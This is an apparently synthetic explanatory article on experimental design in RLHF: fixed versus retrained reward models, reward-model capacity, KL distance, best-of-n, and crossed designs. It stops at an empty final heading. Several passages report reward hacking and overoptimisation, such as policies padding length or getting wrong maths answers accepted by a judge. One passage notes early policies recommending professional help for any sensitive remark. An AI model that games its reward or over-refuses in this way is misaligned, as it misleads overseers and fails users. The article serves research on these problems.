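# Holding the reward model fixed in reinforcement learning experiments, and how its capacity affects policy optimisation

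## Reward models, policies and overoptimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts. A second model, called the reward model, scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF became widely known through the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of post-training (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

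The reward model's scores determine what the policy learns. If a researcher changes both the reward model and the learning rate and the policy improves, nobody can tell which change caused the improvement. This is the reason to hold the reward model fixed when testing other changes, and to study the effects of its size, accuracy and training data separately.

### Where the scores come from

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the classic recipe. Human labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with a better and a worse answer. The researchers then took a language model, removed the layer that predicts the next word, and trained what remained to output a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. For each pair, with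 $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, training minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that one item beats another at $\sigma(d)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $d$ is the difference between their scores. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative log of the probability that the reward model assigns to the human's choice. If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

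The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the result. A raw score of 3 from one reward model therefore can't be compared with a 3 from another. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) dealt with this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by shifting each reward model's scores so that the untrained policy's average was zero.

An LLM judge can also provide the reward, without a special output layer. The researcher shows a language model the prompt and the answer and asks for a verdict. The reward is either the verdict itself or the probability of the word that expresses it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked judges whether the final answer of a maths solution was correct and computed the reward from the difference between the judge's internal scores for "Yes" and "No". Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026),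 in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, showed judges two stories at a time. Some judges immediately output the letter of the story they judged better, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

Developers can also reward maths and code answers with an answer checker, a program that compares the final number with an answer key or runs a set of tests. A checker is usually more trustworthy than a learned model on the final answer, but it gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups answer checkers with human-trained reward models and AI judges as simplified stand-ins for what the developer wants.

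### One training step

Wang's experiments are small enough to follow in full. At each step the training program draws eight problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions, and the policy writes eight solutions to each. The judge scores all 64. The algorithm converts each score into an advantage, a number that expresses how much better the solution did than expected, and then moves the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

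$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$, and $A$ is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Then the next eight problems come up, and the slightly changed policy writes the solutions. Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 such steps. The judge stayed the same throughout, but the answers it had to score did not, and a judge that does well on the first batch may do badly on the two-hundredth.

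Three algorithms recur in this literature, and they use the scores differently:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an extra network to predict the reward, uses the difference between actual and predicted reward as the advantage, and limits how far one update can shift an answer's probability.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no such network: it compares each answer with the others to the same prompt, subtracting the group's mean score and, in the usual version, dividing by the group's standard deviation.
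- Online DPO (direct preference optimisation) needs only a ranking: the policy writes two answers, the reward model picks one, and the update makes the pick more likely relative to the other, with a frozen copy of the initial policy as the reference point.

The choice of algorithm determines how much of the reward model's output reaches the policy. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4, GRPO turns these scores into advantages of about 1.41, 0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. Doubling all four scores, or adding five to each, leaves the advantages unchanged. Online DPO discards even more, since it uses only which answer scored higher, not by how much.

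A reward model therefore also has to distinguish between the answers the policy is currently writing. The spread of its scores over the answers the current policy is likely to give to one prompt is called reward variance. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8B judge (8 billion parameters) was very accurate on a fixed test set, but late in training it gave nearly the same score to every answer in a group. A 1.7B judge kept more spread between the answers and trained the best policy in the comparison. The evidence from eight saved groups per judge suggests that this difference in spread explains the result, but does not prove it. Dividing by the standard deviation does not help a group with almost no spread, because it only magnifies the tiny differences that remain.

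### KL distance and best-of-n

Researchers need a measure of how far training has moved the policy, and the number of steps is a poor one, since a step can be large or small. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial policy, or KL distance:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

One can estimate the KL divergence of the trained policy $\pi$ from the initial policy by sampling answers from $\pi$, dividing each answer's probability under $\pi$ by its probability under the initial policy, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. Gao and colleagues plot their results against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence.

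KL distance can also be part of the training objective. The InstructGPT team used a KL penalty, subtracting a multiple of the log ratio from the reward to discourage the policy from drifting. Wang used no penalty, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all but one group of experiments. Two studies with identical reward models can therefore differ greatly in how strongly they optimise the policy against them.

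There is a way to optimise against a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This suits experiments on reward models well, because the policy's weights can't differ between two conditions if nobody updates them. The standard formula for its KL distance is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

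The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Let $u$ be the fraction of the policy's possible answers, weighted by probability, that score no higher than a given answer. For a random answer $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the KL distance between those two distributions is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log(nu^{n-1})\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 16 this gives 1.8 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives 5.9. The compute needed rises quickly with distance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) went up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, which took about 700 GPU hours for a thousand prompts.

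Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. Papers had quoted it as exact for years, but its derivation assumes that the n answers are all different. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, the true distance never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), however large n gets. The formula is close when the policy rarely writes the same answer twice, so it should work well for essays but poorly for multiple-choice letters.

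KL distance is a reasonable measure of optimisation within one method, but distances from best-of-n and reinforcement learning are not interchangeable. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation.

### When the score rises and the answers do not improve

The proxy reward is the score that the policy is trained to raise. The gold score comes from a separate, fixed standard that never supplies the policy's training reward. This standard may be a larger model, an answer key or human raters. Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while the gold score stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Typically, both scores rise at first and then the gold score starts to fall, a pattern that Gao and colleagues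 measured as a curve.

Length is a common example. People often prefer the fuller of two answers, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to treat length as a sign of quality. This helps early in training, because the policy stops giving one-line replies. Later, the policy pads its answers, which raises the score without telling the reader anything more. LLM judges can have the same bias. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained policies with three different judges, one of which rewarded longer responses, and more of the resulting policy's outputs reached the length limit. Overall quality was about the same under all three judges, so this kind of bias does not necessarily ruin a policy.

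The damage was worse in Wang's maths runs. A 1.5B policy trained against a judge of the same size initially got 61% of held-out problems correct, and the judge accepted 78% of its answers. After 150 steps, the judge accepted 99%, but only 43% were correct. The same training procedure with the answer key as the reward ended at 65% correct, so the procedure itself did not cause the drop. The wrong answers were still coherent. One that a larger, 7B judge accepted worked through every step of a word problem properly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

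Wang avoids the word "overoptimisation" for these results because accuracy showed no detectable gain before it fell. The definition above is looser, since a gold score that never rises also counts as stalled.

A gap between the two scores is not enough to show overoptimisation. In *SeekJudge* (2026), policies learned to operate computer applications while a reward model and a rule-based test both checked every attempt. With one of the reward models, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to the reward model and by 5.1 according to the test. Most of the apparent progress was false, but the policy did get better, and further training might still have been worthwhile.

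### Capacity, accuracy and training data

People call a reward model "strong" to mean that it is large, usually right, or trained on many comparisons. These properties often occur together, but an experiment has to distinguish them. Capacity here means only the parameter count. Accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with a given standard on a given set of answers. The amount of training data is the number of comparisons the model was trained on.

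A judge's accuracy can change a great deal at constant capacity. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B model as a judge and raised its agreement with their gold labels from 60.0% to 83.2%. Two models of about the same size can also differ in accuracy from the start. On the 0.5B policy's answers, Wang found that a 7B Qwen2.5 judge scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one with probability 0.885, compared with 0.829 for a 7B OLMo-2 judge.

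Gao and colleagues found that increasing a reward model's capacity did little without enough data. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size performed close to chance. To separate the effects of capacity and data, they varied the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters while keeping the data at 90,000 comparisons, and separately varied the data while keeping the reward model at 12 million parameters.

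Even in a clean size sweep, models from one family can differ in more than parameter count, because their makers may have trained them differently. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own sweep.

### Two meanings of "fixed"

A reward model is *frozen* if it does not change during a training run. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a frozen judge, whose weights stay fixed while the policy's weights change at every step. Freezing a reward model also requires keeping its prompt, sampling temperature and score scaling fixed, because changing any of these can alter the reward for an identical answer.

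A reward model is *held constant across runs* if every run in a comparison uses the same one. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which tests a safety judge as a source of reward, does this in two conditions. One uses the judge's probability as the reward, and the other converts that probability to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. Because both use the same judge, a difference between the policies suggests that the form of the reward matters.

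A reward model can be frozen during each run without being held constant across runs, and the reverse is also possible. The judge comparison in *QUBRIC* kept the data, starting policy and training settings the same and swapped the judge between runs. Each judge can be frozen in such a design, but the judge has to vary across runs because it is what the experiment tests.

The InstructGPT recipe, by contrast, allows researchers to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, and continue training the policy. Two runs that start with the same reward model can end with different ones, because each retrains on its own policy's answers. Describing a reward model only as "fixed" does not rule this out.

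## Deciding what to hold constant

Two training runs with different reward models are pursuing different goals. A new learning rate changes how a run moves towards its objective, but a new reward model changes the objective. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{init}}),$$

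where $r$ is the reward model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. For a single prompt, the policy that maximises this has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a question, a short correct one and a long wrong one, and initially gives each half the time. One reward model scores the correct answer 1 and the wrong one 0. A second rewards length and reverses these scores. With the same starting policy, prompt and algorithm, and $\beta = 0.5$, perfect optimisation produces a policy that answers correctly 88% of the time under the first reward model and 12% of the time under the second.

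The effect of the swap depends on the policy, because an error in the reward model does little harm while the policy rarely writes the answers that trigger it. If the initial policy gives the long wrong answer only 1% of the time, the two results are 99.9% and 93%, so the worse reward model lowers the result by 7 points instead of 76.

Real runs usually stop well short of this optimum, but the reward model still affects them. Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2B parameters and varied only the reward model's size. Larger reward models raised the peak gold score and weakened the downward pull on it as optimisation continued. A researcher who swaps the reward model therefore changes what the policy is optimised for, how much error it can exploit, and how far it can truly improve before overoptimisation begins.

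### Splitting the difference between two runs

Let $Y(p, r)$ be the gold score that policy $p$ reaches after training against reward model $r$. Here $p$ can stand for anything on the policy's side of the experiment, such as its size, its starting weights or the training algorithm. If one run uses $p_0$ and $r_0$ and another uses $p_1$ and $r_1$, the difference between their scores is the sum of three terms:

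$$
\begin{aligned}
Y(p_1,r_1)-Y(p_0,r_0) ={}& \big[Y(p_1,r_0)-Y(p_0,r_0)\big] && \text{policy effect}\\
&+ \big[Y(p_0,r_1)-Y(p_0,r_0)\big] && \text{reward-model effect}\\
&+ \big[Y(p_1,r_1)-Y(p_1,r_0)-Y(p_0,r_1)+Y(p_0,r_0)\big] && \text{interaction}
\end{aligned}
$$

The interaction is the difference between the effect of changing both the policy and the reward model and the sum of the effects of changing each alone. A study with only the two runs on the left measures one difference, which is not enough to separate the policy effect, the reward-model effect and the interaction. If both runs use the same reward model, the reward-model effect and the interaction are zero by construction, and the whole difference is a policy effect.

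The creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues show how large these terms can be. Their gold evaluator compared stories from snapshots of the policies, and they converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings. The scores below are averages over each run's five best snapshots. They all come from one common set of ratings, so they can be subtracted from each other, unlike Elo scores from separately fitted sets.

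| Policy | 4B judge, verdict only | 14B judge, verdict only | 4B judge, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1467 | 1630 | about 1326 |
| 8B | 1645 | no run | 1402 |

With the 4B verdict-only judge, doubling the policy's size adds 178 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 74% of comparisons. Keeping the 4B policy and moving to a 14B judge adds 163 points, equivalent to winning about 72%. Suppose a team tests a new training algorithm on the 4B policy and, without noticing, also switches from the 4B judge to the 14B one. Even if the algorithm has no effect, the team would see a gain of about 163 points and credit the algorithm with nearly as much improvement as doubling the policy's size.

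An 8B policy with the 14B judge would reach an Elo score of 1808 if the effects of policy size and judge size simply added up. Nobody knows whether they do, because Raychev and colleagues did not run that pairing. They tested eight of the twenty possible combinations of policy and judge size, and at least one of the two models was 4B in each. Their fitted formula for the Elo scores has separate terms for policy size and judge size but no interaction term, so it can't be used to estimate the interaction either.

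The table does contain one complete square, made up of the two policies and the two 4B judges. The judge that reasons first was the more accurate of the two on a fixed test set. Doubling the policy's size adds 178 points with the verdict-only judge but only about 76 with the reasoning judge, which gives an interaction of about −102. Now suppose a team moves to the larger policy and to the more accurate judge at the same time. Its score falls from 1467 to 1402:

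$$178 - 141 - 102 = -65.$$

The team might well conclude that the larger policy is worse, even though it did better with both judges. A replacement judge of equal accuracy would not make the comparison reliable, because two judges with the same error rate can make mistakes on different answers and train the policy toward different behaviour.

These results are tentative because each cell is a single run and the gold evaluator both chose the five best snapshots and scored them. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two 4B judges differently, so the 141 points reflect the whole training recipe, not reasoning alone.

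The interaction is also the noisiest of the three terms. If the results of independent runs of the same configuration have standard deviation $s$, a difference between two runs has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The interaction combines four runs and has standard deviation $2s$, so a researcher needs twice as many repeats per cell to measure it as precisely as a policy effect.

Whether the policy and the reward model interact also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a better policy raises the win rate from 50% to 60% with one reward model and from 80% to 90% with another. The gain is the same in percentage points, so there is no interaction on that scale. In Elo, the gains are 70 and 141 points, so there is one. Researchers should choose the scale before looking at the results.

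### Scaling both models together

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) give an early example of both designs in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. They trained all seven policies against the same 52B reward model in one series of runs, and each policy against a reward model of its own size in another.

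Within the matched series, any difference between a small and a large policy mixes all three terms. Comparing a policy's run against its small, matched reward model with the same-sized policy's run against the 52B reward model in the fixed series isolates the effect of the reward model, because the policy is held constant. Bai and colleagues found that the policies with small matched reward models eventually did poorly, as judged by a separate 52B reward model trained on the other half of the human comparisons.

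Even together, these two series can't show how policy size and reward model size interact. They cover small policies with small reward models, small policies with the large reward model, and the large policy with the large reward model, but not the large policy with a small reward model. That missing combination is arguably of most interest to anyone worried about strong policies and weak supervisors.

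Later in 2022, Gao and colleagues wrote that they had kept the policy size constant, whereas Bai and colleagues had scaled the policy with the reward model. This describes Bai and colleagues' matched series but leaves out their fixed one. The distinction still matters when comparing results across reward-model sizes. In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, the reward model is the one explanation for a difference between sizes, but in the matched series there are at least two, because the policy changes as well.

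The fixed series had its own problem, because almost all the human comparisons used to train the reward models involved answers from 52B language models. Answers from a much smaller policy therefore looked unlike the training data, and Bai and colleagues suspected this was why smaller policies were harder to train. They had to cut some runs short when training became unstable. Using one reward model gives every run the same objective, but it doesn't guarantee that the model scores every policy's answers equally well.

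### Stronger feedback or a stronger teacher?

The same kind of confusion can arise when a whole stage of training changes. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a policy typically first learns to imitate answers written by a teacher model, which is called supervised fine-tuning. A critic model then picks the better of two answers, and the policy learns from those preferences. In early 2024, many open projects used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic. When the second stage improved the policy, the improvement could have come from learning from preferences or from using GPT-4 for the first time in the pipeline.

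Sharma and colleagues tested this by controlling which model served as teacher and which as critic. They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chat prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, and had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts. Their RLAIF pipeline fine-tuned a pretrained model on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, the critic chose between an answer by the teacher and one by the fine-tuned model, and they trained the policy on these choices using DPO with a fixed set of pairs. They compared this pipeline with fine-tuning on a teacher's answers to all the prompts, and repeated the comparison on pretrained models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

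When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, AI feedback could raise the win rate by more than ten percentage points over fine-tuning alone, and only Llama 7B with GPT-4 feedback gained much less. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat the full pipeline for every pretrained model. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the feedback stage added little or nothing, and the same was true of Claude. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the gains came almost entirely from pairing a weak teacher with a strong critic.

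They offer a possible explanation and illustrate it with a simulation. Out of 100 possible answers ranked by true quality, the teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Learning from preferences between its own answers improves the student, but those answers are rarely very good, so there is little to reinforce. Copying the teacher gets the student to the 80th percentile straight away.

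The win rates come from AlpacaEval, in which an evaluator model compares the policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Sharma and colleagues always used the critic as the evaluator too, which weakens the measurement. This should help RLAIF, because the policy trains on the preferences of the model that will grade it, so its failure to win is more striking. However, if GPT-4 rates text higher when it resembles its own, using it as the evaluator would also help a policy that imitates GPT-4. And because changing $r$ also changed how $Y$ was measured, results with the GPT-4 critic and the Claude critic are not on the same scale.

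One smaller experiment in the paper is a complete square. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on preference pairs built from their own answers, then swapped the pairs:

| Model being trained | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The choice of model makes a difference of 23.5 points, the source of the answers makes a difference of 2.6, and the estimated interaction is exactly zero. The standard errors are around 1.7 points per cell. If the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the experiment could have missed a real interaction of several points. The experiment also varied the answers being compared and not the critic, so it doesn't show how the policy and the critic interact.

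An earlier Google study, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), limits this conclusion. It compared critics while keeping the policy the same. On a summarisation task, human annotators preferred the trained policy to the fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time when the critic was much larger than the policy, and 68% of the time when the two were the same size. The larger critic therefore helped slightly, but most of the gain remained without it. The same-size critic and the policy may still have differed in skill, because the critic had general instruction training and the policy was fine-tuned on summaries.

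Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) posed a more direct challenge in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by removing strong models from the preference data. A 3B model wrote every preferred answer and a 1.5B model wrote every rejected one. The larger model's answer always counted as better, without a critic scoring either. They kept the starting checkpoint and prompts of Tülu 3, an open 8B model whose developers had used GPT-4o to score answers from much larger models. The policy trained on the weak pairs matched Tülu 3's average score across 11 benchmarks.

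In a separate test, Geng and colleagues found that imitating weak answers lowered a model's scores, while learning from preferences between them did not. Llama 3.1 8B began with an average benchmark score of 63.9. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers from weaker models lowered it to 56.1, while DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones, raised it to 64.5. This test still relied on a strong model, because GPT-4's scores determined which answer in each pair was preferred. Geng and colleagues also trained the 8B model, without a critic, to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family, and its average rose to 64.3. Learning from preferences can therefore improve a model without a stronger model's help, though the gain here was only 0.4 points.

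The two results are compatible because Sharma and colleagues asked what feedback adds when a policy could simply copy a strong model, while Geng and colleagues studied the case where no strong model is available. A 2025 survey, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, repeats the earlier finding as a caution about AI feedback but adds no new data. A study that credits a gain to AI feedback still needs a baseline that learns directly from the critic model's answers.

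### Why not upgrade both, as developers do?

Developers who build a better policy usually build a better reward model too. For part of their project, Bai and colleagues retrained both about once a week, using fresh human comparisons of the latest policies' answers. An experiment that holds the reward model constant while the policy improves may therefore test a combination that no developer would choose. It could understate what the new policy can do, because an outdated reward model can't identify the policy's best answers, or overstate the danger of overoptimisation.

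The objection is strongest for comparisons between model families. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a policy can do much worse when its reward model comes from a different lineage, even if that reward model scores highly on benchmarks. Suppose a researcher compares a Llama policy with a Qwen policy and trains both against a reward model built on Llama. The reward model is held constant, as it should be, but the Llama policy has an advantage because it shares the reward model's lineage.

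A matched design, in which each policy gets its own reward model, avoids that unfairness. It can show whether the new pair of models works better than the old pair, but not why. A developer who sees an improvement still doesn't know whether to spend the computing budget on the policy or on the reward model.

The way out is to cross the two factors and train every policy against every reward model. With two policies and two reward models this takes four runs. The runs with the old reward model show what the new policy gains if nothing else changes, the diagonal shows what the developer would see after upgrading both, and the interaction shows whether the new policy needs the new reward model to realise its advantage. In the Llama and Qwen example, half of the interaction is the average home advantage:

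$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[Y(L,L) + Y(Q,Q) - Y(L,Q) - Y(Q,L)\big],$$

where the first letter in each pair is the policy's family and the second is the reward model's. A fixed design would have added this advantage to the Llama policy's score without anyone being able to tell. All four runs need the same gold evaluator, preferably from neither family.

| Question | Design | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new policy or training method do better with a given reward model? | Fixed | Vary the policy or method; use one reward model throughout |
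| Does a new reward model train a given policy better? | Fixed, with the roles reversed | Vary the reward model; use one starting policy and method throughout |
| Does the next version of the whole system do better? | Matched | Compare the old pair with the new pair |
| How much does each upgrade contribute, and does one depend on the other? | Crossed | Train every policy against every reward model |

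Holding the reward model fixed is enough for most tests of a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares an ordinary single-player setup with one in which models debate over several turns, using the same starting policy and the same judge for both. The judge is deliberately the weaker model. The policy starts out about as good as the judge at the maths problems and soon overtakes it. A stronger judge would have made the setup more like that of a well-funded product, but the researchers wanted to know which method works better when the supervisor is less capable than the policy. The fixed reward model should suit the question being tested, even if a better one is available.

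Crossing every policy size with every reward model size takes many runs when there are many sizes. A full grid of Bai and colleagues' seven sizes would take 49 runs, compared with 14 for their two series. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) limited the number of runs by combining policies from 9B to 200B with just two reward models, of 32B and 200B. Someone with enough compute for only four configurations should normally combine the smallest and largest policies with the smallest and largest reward models. If there is compute left, repeating those four runs with new random seeds is probably a better use of it than adding sizes in between, because without repeats nobody can tell an interaction of 100 Elo points from an unlucky run.

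## Freezing the reward model during a run, and what changes when it is retrained

All the designs above assume that each reward model stays the same throughout a run. Freezing the weights is easy, but the policy's objective can still change during the run if anything else that affects the scores changes.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained four reward models with different loss functions for an agent that had to reach a goal without collisions. They saved each model and froze it while a policy learned from it. This separates how the reward model learns from how the policy learns, which is hard to do when both are learning at once.

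### What to freeze and record

A cheap check catches most accidental changes. Before training, the researcher sets aside a few hundred prompts with answers, scores them, and scores them again at every checkpoint. The average training reward can move because the policy changed or because the scorer did, but the scores of these fixed answers can move only if the scorer did. Small numerical differences are normal, and a judge that samples its verdicts needs several per answer. The pattern of the changes helps to find the cause:

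| Part of the reward | What to save | How a change shows in the scores of fixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The weights file itself, not only the model's name | Scores move in both directions and some rankings flip |
| Prompt and chat template | The full text, with the markers around each turn | Most scores shift; an LLM judge may give more unreadable verdicts |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, verdicts per answer, token limit for reasoning | Repeated verdicts on one answer agree more or less often; a low limit cuts verdicts off |
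| Input truncation | Token limits for prompt and answer, and which end the program cuts | Only long inputs change |
| Score calibration | Offset and scale, and whether the program recomputes them during training | All scores shift or stretch, but their order stays the same |
| Unreadable verdicts | The parsing code and the value it assigns | Only answers with malformed verdicts change |
| Hosted model | The dated version name and the date of each request | Scores jump on a calendar date, in every running experiment at once |

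A model's name and size don't identify a checkpoint. Raychev and colleagues saved their 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training. It agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step checkpoint trained the better policy.

The effect of calibration depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so stretching the reward scale has no effect. With a KL penalty and no such division, doubling every score is the same as halving the penalty. In the earlier example of a short correct answer and a long wrong one, doubling the scores would move the ideal policy from 88% correct to 98%. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by recalibrating their scores only after the experiments finished.

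The rule for unreadable verdicts can determine which answers the policy learns from. Raychev and colleagues showed the judge each pair of stories in both orders and added up the votes. A judge that always picks the first story gives one vote to each, so the program discards the pair. An unreadable verdict counts as zero, so if one of the two verdicts is unreadable, the other decides the pair, even if it reflects only the order of the stories. A stricter rule would drop any pair with an unreadable verdict.

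Hosted models are the hardest to freeze because the provider can change the model behind a name. If a researcher runs one condition in March and the other in April, a change between the two runs looks like an effect of the treatment. Running both conditions at the same time exposes them to the same change, though it may not affect them equally. Running open weights on the researcher's own machines avoids the problem.

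### How settings get lost

Raychev and colleagues originally described caps of 512 tokens on the prompt and 2,048 on the policy's answer. The surviving launch script, which someone had edited by hand, sets them to 500 and 1,500. The researchers could not recover the final settings of every run, so they advise readers to treat the original caps as nominal.

These are settings of the policy, but they affect the text the judge scores. A story that would have run to 1,800 tokens reaches the judge complete under the higher cap and without its ending under the lower one. If the judge scores unfinished stories lower, the lower cap favours shorter stories. If every run used the same caps, the comparisons between judges still hold and only exact replication is affected. If the caps differed between runs, an apparent effect of judge size could partly be an effect of the cap. Nothing suggests that they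 did, but nobody can now rule it out.

The record of how the KL distances were produced is also incomplete. Some of the stored values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, and the researchers know that at least one set was smoothed. They kept the values but chose not to draw quantitative conclusions from them.

Both losses are easy to prevent. At launch, the training program can save the code version and its final settings, including all defaults and manual changes, in the run's folder. It can save the raw measurements there too.

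### The cost of freezing

As training goes on, the policy's answers look less and less like those in the comparisons a frozen reward model was trained on, and mistakes that used to be rare can become common.

Bai and colleagues saw a sign of this before any reinforcement learning took place. On test pairs where both answers scored above a threshold, the reward model agreed with the human choice less often as they raised the threshold. They suggest that good answers are harder to tell apart, that the training data contained few of them, and that two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. Similar scores would lower accuracy even if the data contained plenty of good answers, so new comparisons could probably fix only part of the drop.

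The drift can also be uneven. The scores of one of their 52B policies rose to the upper edge of the range in the comparison data on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but stayed well inside that range on ordinary requests for help. Earlier policies in the same project had responded to almost any sensitive remark by recommending therapy or professional help.

Gao and colleagues expect this drift to be the main reason gold scores eventually fall. If a reward model's errors were only well-behaved random noise, picking higher-scoring answers would still raise the gold score, though by less than it raises the proxy reward, so such noise can't explain the fall.

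The obvious remedy is to keep collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model as the policy changes. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, with agents that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. People compared clips of one or two seconds throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

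Retraining, however, changes the reward during the run, so Christiano and colleagues preferred algorithms that work well with a changing reward, and they had to adjust the exploration bonus in one of them. A comparison between a frozen and a retrained reward model may therefore need separate tuning for each, or the retrained one could look worse than it is.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues applied the method to chat assistants, retraining the reward model every week. They did this partly because the reward model's accuracy fell among high-scoring answers.

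### How much retraining should help

Gao and colleagues offer an estimate. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ measures how strongly further optimisation pulls the gold score down. It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ of the KL penalty.

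Suppose the researcher splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each. If every round behaves like a fresh start, it adds $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$ to the gold score. Together the $k$ rounds give

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta\, d\log k.$$

The first term is what a single round would have achieved, so the gain from retraining is $\beta\,d\log k$. With $\beta = 0.05$, $d = 10$ and $k = 4$, the gain is about 0.69, on a scale where the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. Eight rounds would give 1.04. Doubling the number of rounds always adds 0.35 but needs twice as many reward models.

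The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ add up. In the example, each round covers a $d$ of 2.5, or 6.25 nats, so the four rounds end 100 nats from the initial policy, not the 25 nats that adding the KL distances would give. Gao and colleagues base the second assumption on single runs, in which KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. That assumption might not hold when each new reward model pushes the policy in a somewhat different direction.

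The formula also can't hold for very short rounds, since it would imply unlimited gains from retraining more and more often. Retraining doesn't change the $\alpha$ term, so it doesn't help with noise-like errors unrelated to drift.

### Four rounds in practice

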